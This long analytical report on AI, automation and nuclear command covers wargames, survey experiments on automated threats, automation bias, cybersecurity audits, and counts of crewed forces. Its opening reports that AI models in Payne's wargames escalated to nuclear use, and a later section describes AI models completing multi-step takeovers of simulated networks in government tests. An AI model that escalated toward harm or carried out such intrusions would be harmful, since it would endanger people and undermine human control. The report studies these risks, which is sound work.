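Payne did not have people play the same game, so we can't know whether they would have been more restrained than the models. He compares the models with real leaders, none of whom has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders, unlike players in a game, risk their own lives and countries. In another wargame, about cyberattacks against nuclear command, some groups of human players also launched nuclear attacks. Payne offers two explanations for the difference between the models and real leaders. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev,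 or people may be less restrained than their record suggests and have been lucky. His game can't distinguish between them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, as Payne expected. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by other researchers, covers nuclear proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. The exact rates from Payne's 21 games will probably not hold for later models. The effect of framing deserves more weight than those rates because the earlier work found it too. If an AI adviser's recommendation changes greatly with the wording of the question, whoever words the question has a large influence on the decision.

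### Whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible

Governments might also break their promises of human control because automated threats work better. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this in *Out of the Loop* with three survey experiments in Britain, the first on 800 members of the public, the second on about 1,060 more, and the third on 117 members of Parliament.

All of them read the Estonia scenario, set in 2030. In it, Vladimir Putin first vaguely warned NATO to keep its missiles and strike aircraft out of the fighting. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used either. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs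 read both in random order.

In the first public study, automation raised people's average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points and increased the share strongly opposed to defying Russia from 11% to 20%. However, the description of the automated system explicitly stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The second study omitted that sentence. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

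The MPs are more important, since they are much closer to the actual decision. The table gives their average answers.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
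| Chance that Russia would use one by mistake | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation had no significant effect on whether the MPs believed the threat. In a 2026 article about the experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz did not separate the MPs from the public and wrote that automated threats were more credible, which is wrong for the MPs.

Automating the threat lowered the MPs' support for defying Russia by about nine percentage points, or some ten MPs out of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and that nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

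A leader who wanted to intimidate NATO would get most of the benefit without automation. Moving from a vague warning to an explicit threat produced about two-thirds of the total increase in the MPs' opposition on the seven-point scale, and automating the threat produced the rest.

The experiment also avoided the problem of verification by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubts about this could weaken the effect. A survey also doesn't show what MPs would do after days of argument with ministers, allies and voters. The results suggest a small incentive to automate. For a government that could already retaliate, it probably wouldn't outweigh the risk of a mistaken launch.

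### When human control is only nominal

Reserving a decision for a person may achieve little if that person sees only what a machine has selected. A president would still decide, but whoever controlled the software could largely determine what he chose.

Schwartz and Horowitz give the Cold War example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing belief in American aggression, so its assessments reflected the same bias. Although people made all the decisions, these assessments contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

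A military can also weaken human control without changing who gives approval. The Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender in choosing targets in Gaza. According to a Washington Post report cited by Computer Weekly, two sources said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from people to confirm a Lavender prediction, but dropped that rule at the start of the war. If they are right, officers could still reject a target but had less independent information to judge it by.

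The earlier false-alarm example shows how much this could matter if the reviewer now accepts some of the alarms without checking them. The other assumptions stay the same, including one false alarm every two years. The percentages are again invented, because the experiments provide no estimate for trained officers.

| Alarms accepted without checking | False alarms passed per 1,000 years | Average gap between them | Chance that a passed alarm is real |
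|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 200 years | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 100 years | 9% |
| 10% | 55 | 18 years | 1.7% |
| 25% | 129 | 8 years | 0.7% |
| All | 500 | 2 years | 0.2% |

If the reviewer leaves just 1% of alarms unchecked, twice as many false alarms get through. If he leaves 10% unchecked, more than nine in ten of the false alarms that get through are ones he didn't check, so making him better at checking would hardly help.

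Relying on filtered information does not by itself make human control meaningless, though. Presidents have controlled nuclear weapons while relying on officers who decide what to pass on, and the people in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment deferred to human analysts too. It matters more whether the person deciding has a source of information that does not pass through the same software, and enough time and confidence to use it.

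A nominal reviewer may also be better than none, since even a deferential officer might occasionally reject a false alarm, as Petrov did. But having a reviewer could encourage engineers to accept more false alarms.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that the easiest remedy, warning users that a system is unreliable, does little to reduce their reliance on it. People followed the AI only about 1.7 percentage points less often when the survey described it as still in testing than when it described it as extensively tested. People with little trust in AI mostly ignored the description, which had more effect on those who trusted AI in general.

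**Independent information** has better support, although most of it comes from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers could check the display against the sensors. The survey also offers some indirect support. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right, so those with better judgement apparently relied less on the adviser.

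Officers could protect that judgement by recording their own assessment before they see the machine's. Everyone in the survey did this, since the advice came only after a first answer, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's classification from the start. Horowitz and Kahn did not include a group that saw the advice first, so they couldn't measure how much the order matters. This practice would be easy to test and, if it worked, inexpensive to adopt, but it would be hard to follow in a crisis with only a few minutes for the whole assessment.

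The evidence on training is mixed. Horowitz and Kahn studied how people who had done badly in practice changed their answers after AI advice. Only about half of the changes made by those with little background in AI were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with close to 70% for those with the most. Familiarity with AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad. But the researchers did not assign anyone to a training course, and people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways.

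A short course on AI might even lead officers to trust the machine more without making them better at spotting its errors. In the survey, people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more often than people with almost none, and a few hours of instruction could move officers from the second group to the first. Practice at recognising false alarms, which the Patriot crews had lacked, seems more promising than general lessons about AI.

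**More time** should help too, but these experiments are poor evidence for it. People in the survey followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also a worse view of the aircraft, and always came last, when people may have been tired. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test the effect of time pressure on automation bias because they consider it well established by earlier research. Payne's deadlines applied to AI models, so his results are not evidence of how a president would cope with six minutes.

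Faster software will not automatically give people more time to think. Military sources told the Washington Post that AI had turned weeks of planning for the American campaign against Iran into "real-time operations". Commanders seem to have used the time saved to attack faster. In nuclear command, a government would have to decide in advance to give any minutes saved on detection to the people assessing the attack.

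Armed forces could also test directly whether their reviewing officers have real control, by planting false recommendations in exercises without telling the officers which ones, and counting how many they reject. If officers accepted nearly all of them, their approval would add almost no control. If they rejected all of 300 planted errors, their true rate of accepting such errors would probably be below 1%, at least under exercise conditions. The exercises would need to include genuine attacks as well, because an officer who rejects everything would also reject every planted error.

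## Security audits and the risk of hacking

An enemy could plant false data in a warning system, much as an examiner might in an exercise, but would pick the worst moment and try to make the data convincing. The false alarms of the Cold War were accidents, and people recognized several of them as false as soon as they checked a second source of data. A competent attacker would expect that check. The risk of hacking is a common argument for keeping people in the launch decision, but its strength depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

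### What a person can and cannot stop

A cyberattack on nuclear command could feed false data to the people judging whether an attack is real, stop a genuine order from reaching the forces, or send the forces a forged one.

A person guards against false data mainly by having another source of information, as officers did in November 1979. If every source showed the same corrupted data, an officer would have only the kind of general knowledge that Petrov used. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) considers attacks on data the most dangerous and most likely kind of cyberattack. She argues that even a small manipulation could lead operators to distrust everything the system shows them, including real warnings.

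Human control does not protect against a launch order being blocked, and it can make blocking one easier. If only the president can order a launch, an enemy can keep the whole force from launching by cutting off the president and his successors. Schneider points out that there are few command posts and few links between them, partly to prevent a rogue official from launching, and that losing them could disable the entire network.

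Human operators provide more protection against a forged order, provided that a launch requires physical action. An intruder who controlled the communications network would still need two officers in a launch centre to check the message against their sealed codes and act on it. But if the intruder had valid codes, the crew would probably obey, because they are trained to, so much of the protection comes from the codes.

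| Attack | Does a human step help? | What else a government needs |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Yes, if the person has an independent source | Separate sensors and time to compare them |
| Blocked order | No, and it may hurt | Several routes, and successors who can take over |
| Forged order | Yes, if people must act physically | Codes that an intruder cannot obtain |

### What the audits found

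Detailed security tests of nuclear command are presumably secret, so most of the public evidence concerns other weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests in which people playing the enemy tried to break into major weapons that the Pentagon was developing. Using fairly simple tools, they took control "relatively easily" and worked "largely undetected". Journal of Cyber Policy's *Checking In On the GAO Report. Yeah, That One…* quotes a further finding that operators sometimes could not respond effectively. The people running these systems mostly didn't notice the intrusions, and a human on the loop is not much use without knowing that something is wrong.

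Clark (2018), in *Document*, notes that investigators "routinely" found flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job, although the officials in charge of the programmes had expressed high confidence in its security. GAO attributed the problem partly to how computerised weapons had become and partly to the Pentagon being slow to take their security seriously.

The 2018 findings could overstate or understate the number of flaws in weapons in service. The blog post *DOD Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes GAO's warning that flaws found during development may be gone by the time a weapon enters service. But the testers did not examine every system, so GAO thought the known flaws were probably a small part of the total, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018).

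Eight years later, the Pentagon was still leaving some cybersecurity tests until late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 costly programmes, including one to replace the engines, cockpit displays and electrical power system of the B-52, a bomber that carries both nuclear and conventional weapons. Programme officials plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has started, although Pentagon guidance recommended running them during development, when there is more time and money to fix any problems. The programme's next cybersecurity assessment has also slipped by four months. Officials say their production plan balances risk against an urgent need to replace ageing engines, and that flight tests will have run for 18 months before they modify the first production aircraft.

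One programme is not enough to judge the other 103. A flaw in a bomber's engine controls or displays could keep bombers on the ground, which for the president would have much the same effect as a blocked order, but it couldn't be used to order a nuclear attack.

The Defense Science Board, which had reviewed the Patriot shootdowns, looked more directly at nuclear forces in an 18-month study, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). It concluded that the armed forces "cannot be confident" their networks would keep working under attack from a reasonably competent enemy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flimsy cybersecurity for US military is 'magnet to US opponents'*. Paganini's *US nation’s military considered unprepared for a cyber-conflict* reports a senior defence official's reply that the Pentagon had "great confidence" in the security of nuclear command.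 The official may have been right, since nuclear command has stricter rules than other systems and much of it was old and isolated. But programme officials were also confident about the weapons that GAO's testers broke into, so official confidence is not very good evidence of security.

The Defense Science Board recommended splitting the force so that its key parts would survive a comprehensive cyberattack, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*. Besides the nuclear forces, it wanted to protect a handful of conventional bombers, submarines carrying cruise missiles, and the command systems for them, according to The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military*. These forces would have fewer connections to the sensors and networks that make the rest of the military so effective, which would give attackers fewer ways in. Another of the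 board's task forces advised against making new nuclear weapons "networked by default", Federal News Network reported. The board mostly addressed the risk of hacking by reducing connections, and none of this advice involved adding people.

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

Leaders who fear that an enemy has broken into their nuclear command might strike before they lose the ability to. They might also hold back, or hand the launch decision to someone or something the enemy can't cut off. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested these possibilities in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges, a national laboratory and other places.

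Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command, a known weakness in its own, both, or neither. The briefing described the weapon as very likely to work and able to stop the other side from launching for an unknown period. Because the game was about blocked orders, its results don't show how leaders would react to false data or forged orders.

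| Team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Own weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, every team that used them had the cyber weapon. If the researchers divided the teams about evenly, roughly nine teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons and none without it did, which would rarely happen by chance.

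Knowing about their own weakness did not push teams to use nuclear weapons early. No team's written plan gave fear of hacking as a reason for a nuclear strike. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some of them simply doubted that their weapons would work, and restraint of this kind would disappear if the team found a way to launch without the damaged network.

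Many teams planned to let lower commanders launch, or to automate the launch. Schneider and colleagues give no percentage, so it is hard to say how common such plans were, but they quote several. One team wanted to stress "dead hand orders" to its forces as a warning to the enemy. Another gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and intended to tell the enemy so. Under the second plan, a commander who mistook a computer fault like that of June 1980 for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

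The players also trusted their own cyber weapon more than its description justified. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those that also had a weakness. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Many teams combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on the enemy's nuclear weapons, assuming the enemy couldn't respond for a while.

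These games lasted about three hours and had no opponent to react, and only 16% of the players claimed nuclear expertise. Players only had to write "automate the launch" on a form, whereas a real government would have to build the system and persuade its generals to accept it. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful. That makes the finding of restraint more convincing, because even a severe weakness did not lead to early use, but it may exaggerate the appeal of automation. The game still complicates the use of hacking as an argument for human control. Fear of false data or forged orders gives a government a reason to keep people in the decision, but fear of blocked orders gives it a reason to take them out, and most governments presumably fear all of these.

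### AI models as attackers

The audits of 2013 and 2018 assumed human attackers, whose skill and time are limited, but AI is easing those limits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network has around 20 computers on four connected subnetworks.

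AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

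Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six might be luck. The longer trend is much clearer. Two years before the April test, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, and AI companies have released newer models since that test. The skill may also spread quickly. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the leading models in AISI's tests, and by July 2026 AISI had measured a smaller gap. AISI cautioned that the smaller gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the leading models' most recent jumps.

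The simulated networks have no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Detection could matter a great deal in a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, a 32-step attack would go unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). If the chance were 1% per step, which is plausible given GAO's account of testers working largely undetected, the attack would go unnoticed about 72% of the time.

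The tests show even less about isolated military networks, because they start with the attacker already inside, and isolation is mainly meant to keep attackers out. AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems once it has access. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* argues that the difficulty of reaching nuclear command remotely, and controlling it unnoticed, "cannot be overstated". Schneider likewise rates command posts as the hardest targets, though also the most dangerous if an attack succeeded. Nuclear command also includes old and unusual equipment that a model may have little information about.

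AI has made hacking skill easier to obtain, but access is probably the main obstacle to hacking nuclear command systems. The results are more worrying for the ordinary networks around those systems, such as those of suppliers and maintenance contractors, and for new systems that have more outside connections than older ones.

### Whether the person is the real protection

Sceptics can argue, largely correctly, that old, separate hardware has protected nuclear command from hackers more than its officers have. Lawfare's *Summary* of the 2018 audit notes that networked weapons are more vulnerable than earlier generations, although both had plenty of human operators. An automatic launch system on isolated hardware might therefore be harder to hack than a human-controlled one on a modern network.

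But an automatic system can't be isolated in the same way. It needs a live connection from the sensors to the launchers, so false data entering through the sensors could cause a launch. A person who reads a screen in one system and turns a key in another breaks that connection. The person may still act on a mistaken belief, but can't transfer malicious software between the systems. This is probably the best security argument for a human step, and it applies even to an officer who uses no judgement.

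People have weaknesses that machines don't. An enemy can bribe, blackmail or deceive them, and fake voices and video are making deception easier. The two-person rule makes this harder. Replacing crews with software would shift the insider risk from the officers who turn the keys to the engineers who write and maintain the code, and a single dishonest engineer could do more damage. Suppose a country has 20 launch centres with two officers each. To launch from all of them, an enemy would have to recruit all 40 officers, but if the centres ran identical software, one hidden change might be enough. To block every launch, the enemy would need either 20 officers, one per centre, or one change to the code.

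AI can also strengthen the defence, and AISI expects the improvements to be large. A defender can use the same models to find flaws in a system before an enemy does, but the flaws must then be repaired, which is slow for a bomber already in production. Using AI to compare sensor data could help to expose accidental false alarms, and would also make false data harder to plant. Schneider warns that the comparison software then becomes a target itself, and that operators who don't understand how it works may have trouble judging when to believe it. Neither use requires giving AI any part in the launch decision, so a government could have nearly all of these benefits and keep its promise of human control.

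### What modernisation changes

The United States began a modernisation effort in 2017 that is replacing much of its old analogue nuclear command equipment with digital systems. Schneider and colleagues put the cost at over $77 billion. Hays expects the digital systems to be faster and more resilient, but says they also bring network and supply-chain security problems that the analogue ones either lacked or had in a different form.

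The relative risks of the three kinds of attack will probably change. A network with more sensors and more routes for messages is harder to cut, so orders are less likely to be blocked. During most of the Cold War, warning of missile launches depended on a few satellites, and losing some would have been devastating. Schneider thinks attacks on single sensors now matter much less. But data from the sensors increasingly goes to a few large processing centres, and an attacker who corrupted one could change what everyone sees.

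Suppose an enemy must corrupt two separate warning systems to make a false attack look real, and has a 10% chance of corrupting each. The chance of success is 1%. If both systems send their data through one processing centre, which the enemy has a 5% chance of corrupting, the chance of success rises to about 6%, even though the centre is harder to corrupt than either system. An officer who compared the two systems' screens would still feel that he was checking, but both screens would show the output of the same computers.

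Many of the newer sensors and processing centres serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack one to win a conventional battle, and the other side might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Separate networks would avoid this, although Schneider argues that they would also make it easier for an attacker to tell what it was hitting.

She writes that governments can either build several overlapping processing and command centres, which costs more, or put stronger defences around a few, which is cheaper but can't be proven secure in advance. She also recommends keeping manual ways to operate when the network fails. The cheapest useful measure for human control may be to keep one simple source of warning that bypasses the shared computers, even if it is less accurate than the new system.

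Modernisation also affects which vehicles need crews. A Minuteman III takes no commands after launch, so an enemy has none to block or forge. An uncrewed nuclear bomber would be more exposed. If people flew it remotely, it would need a constant link that an enemy could attack for hours, and if it flew itself, it would still need to receive any recall order. A crewed bomber needs only an occasional short message. Programmers could make an uncrewed bomber turn back unless it received a valid order, which would cover a loss of contact, but a crew could also deal with contradictory or nonsensical orders. The same argument applies to conventional drones, but armed forces already seem willing to risk losing one of them to a hacker.

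## Counts of crewed and uncrewed forces, and how earlier forecasts fared

If the United States permanently kept crews aboard its nuclear bombers, it would rule out automating about 2% of the Air Force's aircraft but about two-thirds of its bombers. Forecasters therefore have to choose what to count before they can estimate how much of a force is reserved for people. That choice also affects the uncrewed share, which has fallen in recent years, and how accurate past forecasts appear.

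### How much of the force might stay crewed

No public commitment requires a crew aboard a nuclear bomber or submarine, so any estimate is of the forces a government could plausibly reserve for crews, not those it has reserved.

The Air Force had 4,865 aircraft on 30 September 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF & USSF Almanac 2026* (2026). Two types of bomber have a nuclear role, the B-2 (20 aircraft) and the B-52H (76). Adding four E-4Bs, airborne command posts from which leaders could direct a nuclear war, brings the total to 100 aircraft, or 2.1% of the fleet. Cancian (2021), in *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2022*, also puts the nuclear bomber force at 96. Fewer bombers can carry nuclear weapons, because the United States converted some B-52Hs to conventional use under New START. If half of the B-52Hs were conventional, the nuclear share of the fleet would be 1.3%.

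The Navy has 14 ballistic-missile submarines, which make up about 5% of its roughly 290 ships but 20% of its roughly 70 submarines. It also flies about 16 E-6Bs, the aircraft that relay launch orders. Together with the Air Force's 100 reserved aircraft, the E-6Bs make up about 0.9% of the roughly 13,000 American military aircraft.

Personnel figures vary even more. The Air Force controls its 400 Minuteman III missiles from 45 launch centres, each staffed by two officers, so about 90 launch officers are on duty at any moment. That is 0.03% of the 317,000 active-duty personnel listed in the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026). Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles and bombers, has 27,810 active-duty members, or 8.8% of the total.

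| Possible reserved group | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nuclear bombers and command posts | All 4,865 Air Force aircraft | 2.1% |
| The same 100 aircraft | 3,884 Air Force aircraft, without trainers | 2.6% |
| 96 nuclear bombers | 141 bombers | 68% |
| 14 ballistic-missile submarines | About 290 Navy ships | 5% |
| The same 14 submarines | About 70 submarines | 20% |
| About 90 launch officers on duty | 317,000 active-duty Air Force personnel | 0.03% |
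| 27,810 members of Global Strike Command | 317,000 active-duty Air Force personnel | 8.8% |

The two personnel figures differ by a factor of about 300. The larger one covers the whole command, which in 2021 included the entire bomber force and its support, according to Camp's *Global Strike Command commander addresses Congressional committee*. Many of these people are mechanics, guards or crews of the B-1B, a bomber with no nuclear role. But the figure leaves out the Navy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s*, Vice Admiral Richard Correll credits the command with two-thirds of the nuclear triad (the missiles, bombers and submarines) and 68% of nuclear command and control systems.

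The smaller figure is closer to the number of military jobs that governments have reserved for people, although it needs raising in a forecast of automation to allow for shifts, leave and training. The two-person rule protects launch officers' jobs, but promises of human control would not stop the Air Force from using robots to repair bombers or patrol the fences around missile silos.

The reserved share of aircraft could also be much larger than 2%. Some F-15Es, F-16s and F-35As can carry nuclear bombs, and the Air Force has 1,543 aircraft of these three types. If it kept a crew in every aircraft of any type with a nuclear role, the reserved share would be 34%. Nobody seems to have proposed such a broad rule, and most of these fighters have only conventional missions. A more natural rule would cover only the squadrons assigned to nuclear missions, but the Air Force does not publish enough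 data to count them. It also withheld its inventory by major command from the 2026 almanac, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026).

A broad rule is more plausible for bombers. The Air Force plans to replace the B-1B and the B-2 with at least 100 B-21s, all of them dual-capable (able to carry conventional or nuclear weapons). Every bomber type in its fleet would then have a nuclear role. If the rest of the fleet stayed the same size, 100 B-21s would raise the reserved share of Air Force aircraft from 2.1% to 3.7%. Correll has endorsed buying 140 to 150, and 150 would raise the share to 4.6%.

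A reasonable working estimate is therefore that the Air Force will keep crews in 2% to 5% of its aircraft for nuclear reasons alone. The share could also be zero, because the Air Force could fly nuclear bombers without crews and still leave the launch decision to the president.

### The B-21 and its two pilots

The B-21 Raider is the best available test of whether the United States will keep crews in its nuclear bombers, because the Air Force planned from the start for it to be able to fly without a crew. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *B-21 Raider* describes the aircraft as nuclear-capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, traces the idea to at least 2015, when a Pentagon audit mentioned a desire for an uncrewed mode or a way to add one quickly.

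General Thomas Bussiere, the previous head of Global Strike Command, recommended flying the B-21 with one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who manages weapons and sensors. On 9 July 2026 the Air Force chose two pilots instead. It explained in *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* that two pilots best suit the aircraft's "mission profile", and mentioned very long flights through heavily defended airspace. It also wanted to keep the combat experience of its weapon systems officers, so it will train some of them as pilots.

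The announcement gave no nuclear reason. Trevithick points out that with two pilots, one can sleep while the other flies on a flight that can last more than a day, and either can take over in an emergency. Bussiere's plan could have provided some of these benefits by teaching the weapon systems officer to fly the aircraft home.

The decision is much weaker evidence about automation than it appears, because both plans put two people aboard. The Air Force was choosing the second person's training, not how many people software could replace. It also did not reject uncrewed flight. Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, called optional crewing "a future capability" in a January 2026 interview with The War Zone (*B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General*) and said he was planning for crews for now.

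Earlier, while the Air Force was still planning its new bomber, Lieutenant General Dave Deptula dismissed the idea that an uncrewed version might carry nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying, "We could do it, [but] why would you?" His remark is the most direct statement of a nuclear reason for keeping the crew, but he made it at an industry event, and the only explanation reported was an appeal to common sense.

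Lieutenant General James Kowalski, another former head of Global Strike Command, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nary a Binary Issue* that he had seen no good argument that removing the crew would make a long-range bomber more effective. He also questioned whether artificial intelligence could reliably bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft home from a chaotic environment. The Air Force now puts the B-21's average cost at $692 million in 2022 dollars, so losing one would be even more expensive. Davis said that cost and small numbers were also part of the reason the B-2 was given two pilots.

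Kowalski's doubts apply to conventional missions as much as nuclear ones, and they should weaken if software improves. An objection like Deptula's might hold however much software improves. The reasons the Air Force published in 2026 resemble Kowalski's, which suggests that it could reconsider having a crew once software can handle the mission. It may also have nuclear reasons that it keeps secret, as it does with much else about the B-21.

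There will be plenty of time to reconsider the July decision. The Air Force expects to field its first B-21s in 2027, and they could easily still be flying in the 2050s, given that its B-2s are on average 29 years old and its B-52Hs 63. A forecaster should count the B-21 as crewed for its first years in service but should not treat the decision as permanent. It is safer to assume that the B-52H will stay crewed, because Cancian expects it to serve into at least the 2040s and the Air Force has announced no plan to fly it without a crew.

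The Air Force might also fly the B-21 uncrewed on conventional missions and with pilots on nuclear ones, which would be consistent with Deptula's objection. The same bomber could then be crewed one week and uncrewed the next, so a forecaster would have to count crewed and uncrewed bomber missions rather than aircraft.

### The uncrewed share has fallen

About 3.9% of the Air Force's aircraft were uncrewed in September 2025, down from nearly 7% a few years earlier. The first three rows of the table use Cancian's figures, and the last uses the almanac's.

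| Date | Uncrewed aircraft | All aircraft | Uncrewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 21 | 5,290 | 0.4% |
| 2010 | 253 | 5,244 | 4.8% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 361 | 5,451 | 6.6% |
| September 2025 | 191 | 4,865 | 3.9% |

Between the last two dates, the crewed fleet shrank by 8%, from 5,090 to 4,674 aircraft, while the uncrewed fleet shrank by 47%. The remaining uncrewed aircraft are 182 MQ-9 Reapers and nine RQ-4 Global Hawks, which are large, high-flying reconnaissance drones. The two sources may count aircraft slightly differently. The Heritage Foundation lists 231 MQ-9s, which would put the uncrewed share at 4.9%, still lower than before.

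The decline followed several years when the Air Force bought almost no drones. It bought only 12 MQ-9s in fiscal 2020 (CSIS, *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2020*), and its fiscal 2021 budget included no uncrewed aircraft (CSIS, *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2021*). The fiscal 2022 request was for 91 crewed aircraft and no uncrewed ones. The almanac's budget tables show no money for buying MQ-9s or RQ-4s from 2027 to 2031. The Senate defence bill's minimum of 180 MQ-9s would therefore keep that fleet at about its present size.

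The main reason for the decline seems to be that the Reaper suited a different kind of war. It is slow and easy to see, and it has no defences, so it can operate only where an enemy cannot shoot it down. Iran destroyed a Navy version of the Global Hawk, another large drone, in 2019. The Reaper's weakness hardly mattered over Iraq and Afghanistan, but the Air Force now expects to need aircraft for a war with China or Russia.

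The Air Force is testing uncrewed jets, called "collaborative combat aircraft", that could reverse the trend. The almanac's table does not yet include any. These jets would raise the uncrewed share without necessarily replacing pilots, because the Air Force intends them to fly alongside crewed fighters, including its next one, the F-47.

The 3.9% figure also leaves out small drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aircraft Total Active Inventory (TAI)* counts aircraft assigned to operating forces for missions, training, testing or maintenance, and it lists only full-sized types. The 2026 table also omits the RQ-170 reconnaissance drone, although the same almanac lists it among the aircraft of a wing in Nevada. An earlier edition included 73 QF-16s, which are old fighters converted into targets. The next table shows how much these counting rules affect the percentage. Each row after the first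 makes one change to the almanac's figures, and the number of small drones is invented.

| What the count includes | Uncrewed share |
|---|---|
| Reapers and Global Hawks only | 3.9% |
| The Heritage Foundation's higher number of Reapers | 4.9% |
| 73 target aircraft | 5.3% |
| 400 Minuteman III missiles | 11.2% |
| 5,000 small drones | 53% |

A journalist who counted 5,000 hand-launched drones as aircraft could report that most Air Force aircraft were uncrewed, even though the drones had replaced no pilots. Those drones would account for very little of the fleet's total cost or payload. Comparing aircraft that do similar jobs is more useful for a forecast about replacing crews.

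The figures also show the risk of extending a short trend. A straight line through the 2005 and 2010 shares would have projected about 18% for 2025, more than four times the actual figure.

### Targets set by Congress and the Pentagon

The defence act for fiscal 2001, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–398* (2000), set goals for one-third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and one-third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. Senators backed the goals with an extra $246.3 million to speed up the technology.

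The military missed both goals by a wide margin. The Air Force had no uncrewed bombers in 2010 and still has none. By 2015 the Army had used thousands of small robots to deal with roadside bombs, but it had no uncrewed combat vehicles in regular service.

Deep strike normally means getting past an enemy's defences to reach distant targets, which a Reaper can't do. A generous scorer could still count Reapers, because they carry missiles, and judge the aircraft goal met. The Air Force now has 182 Reapers and 141 bombers, so 56% of this combined group is uncrewed. The goal would have been easier to judge if Congress had named the types of aircraft it meant.

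In 2005 the Pentagon published a roadmap for uncrewed aircraft up to 2030. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005) reproduces the roadmap's timetable, which gave five-year periods in which drones would supplement or perhaps replace crewed aircraft in various missions. The table lists the end of each period as the deadline.

| Deadline | Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|
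| 2010 | Relaying communications | Roughly met, by Global Hawks |
| 2010 | Suppressing air defences, in place of the EA-6B | Missed; the Navy bought the crewed EA-18G |
| 2015 | Collecting signals intelligence | Met, by Global Hawks |
| 2015 | Maritime patrol | Late; the Navy first deployed its Triton drone in 2020 |
| 2015 | Striking heavily defended targets | Missed |
| 2020 | Refuelling other aircraft | Missed |
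| 2020 | Combined strike and suppression of air defences | Missed |
| 2025 | Surveillance and battle management, in place of the E-3 and E-8 | Missed; 16 crewed E-3s remain |
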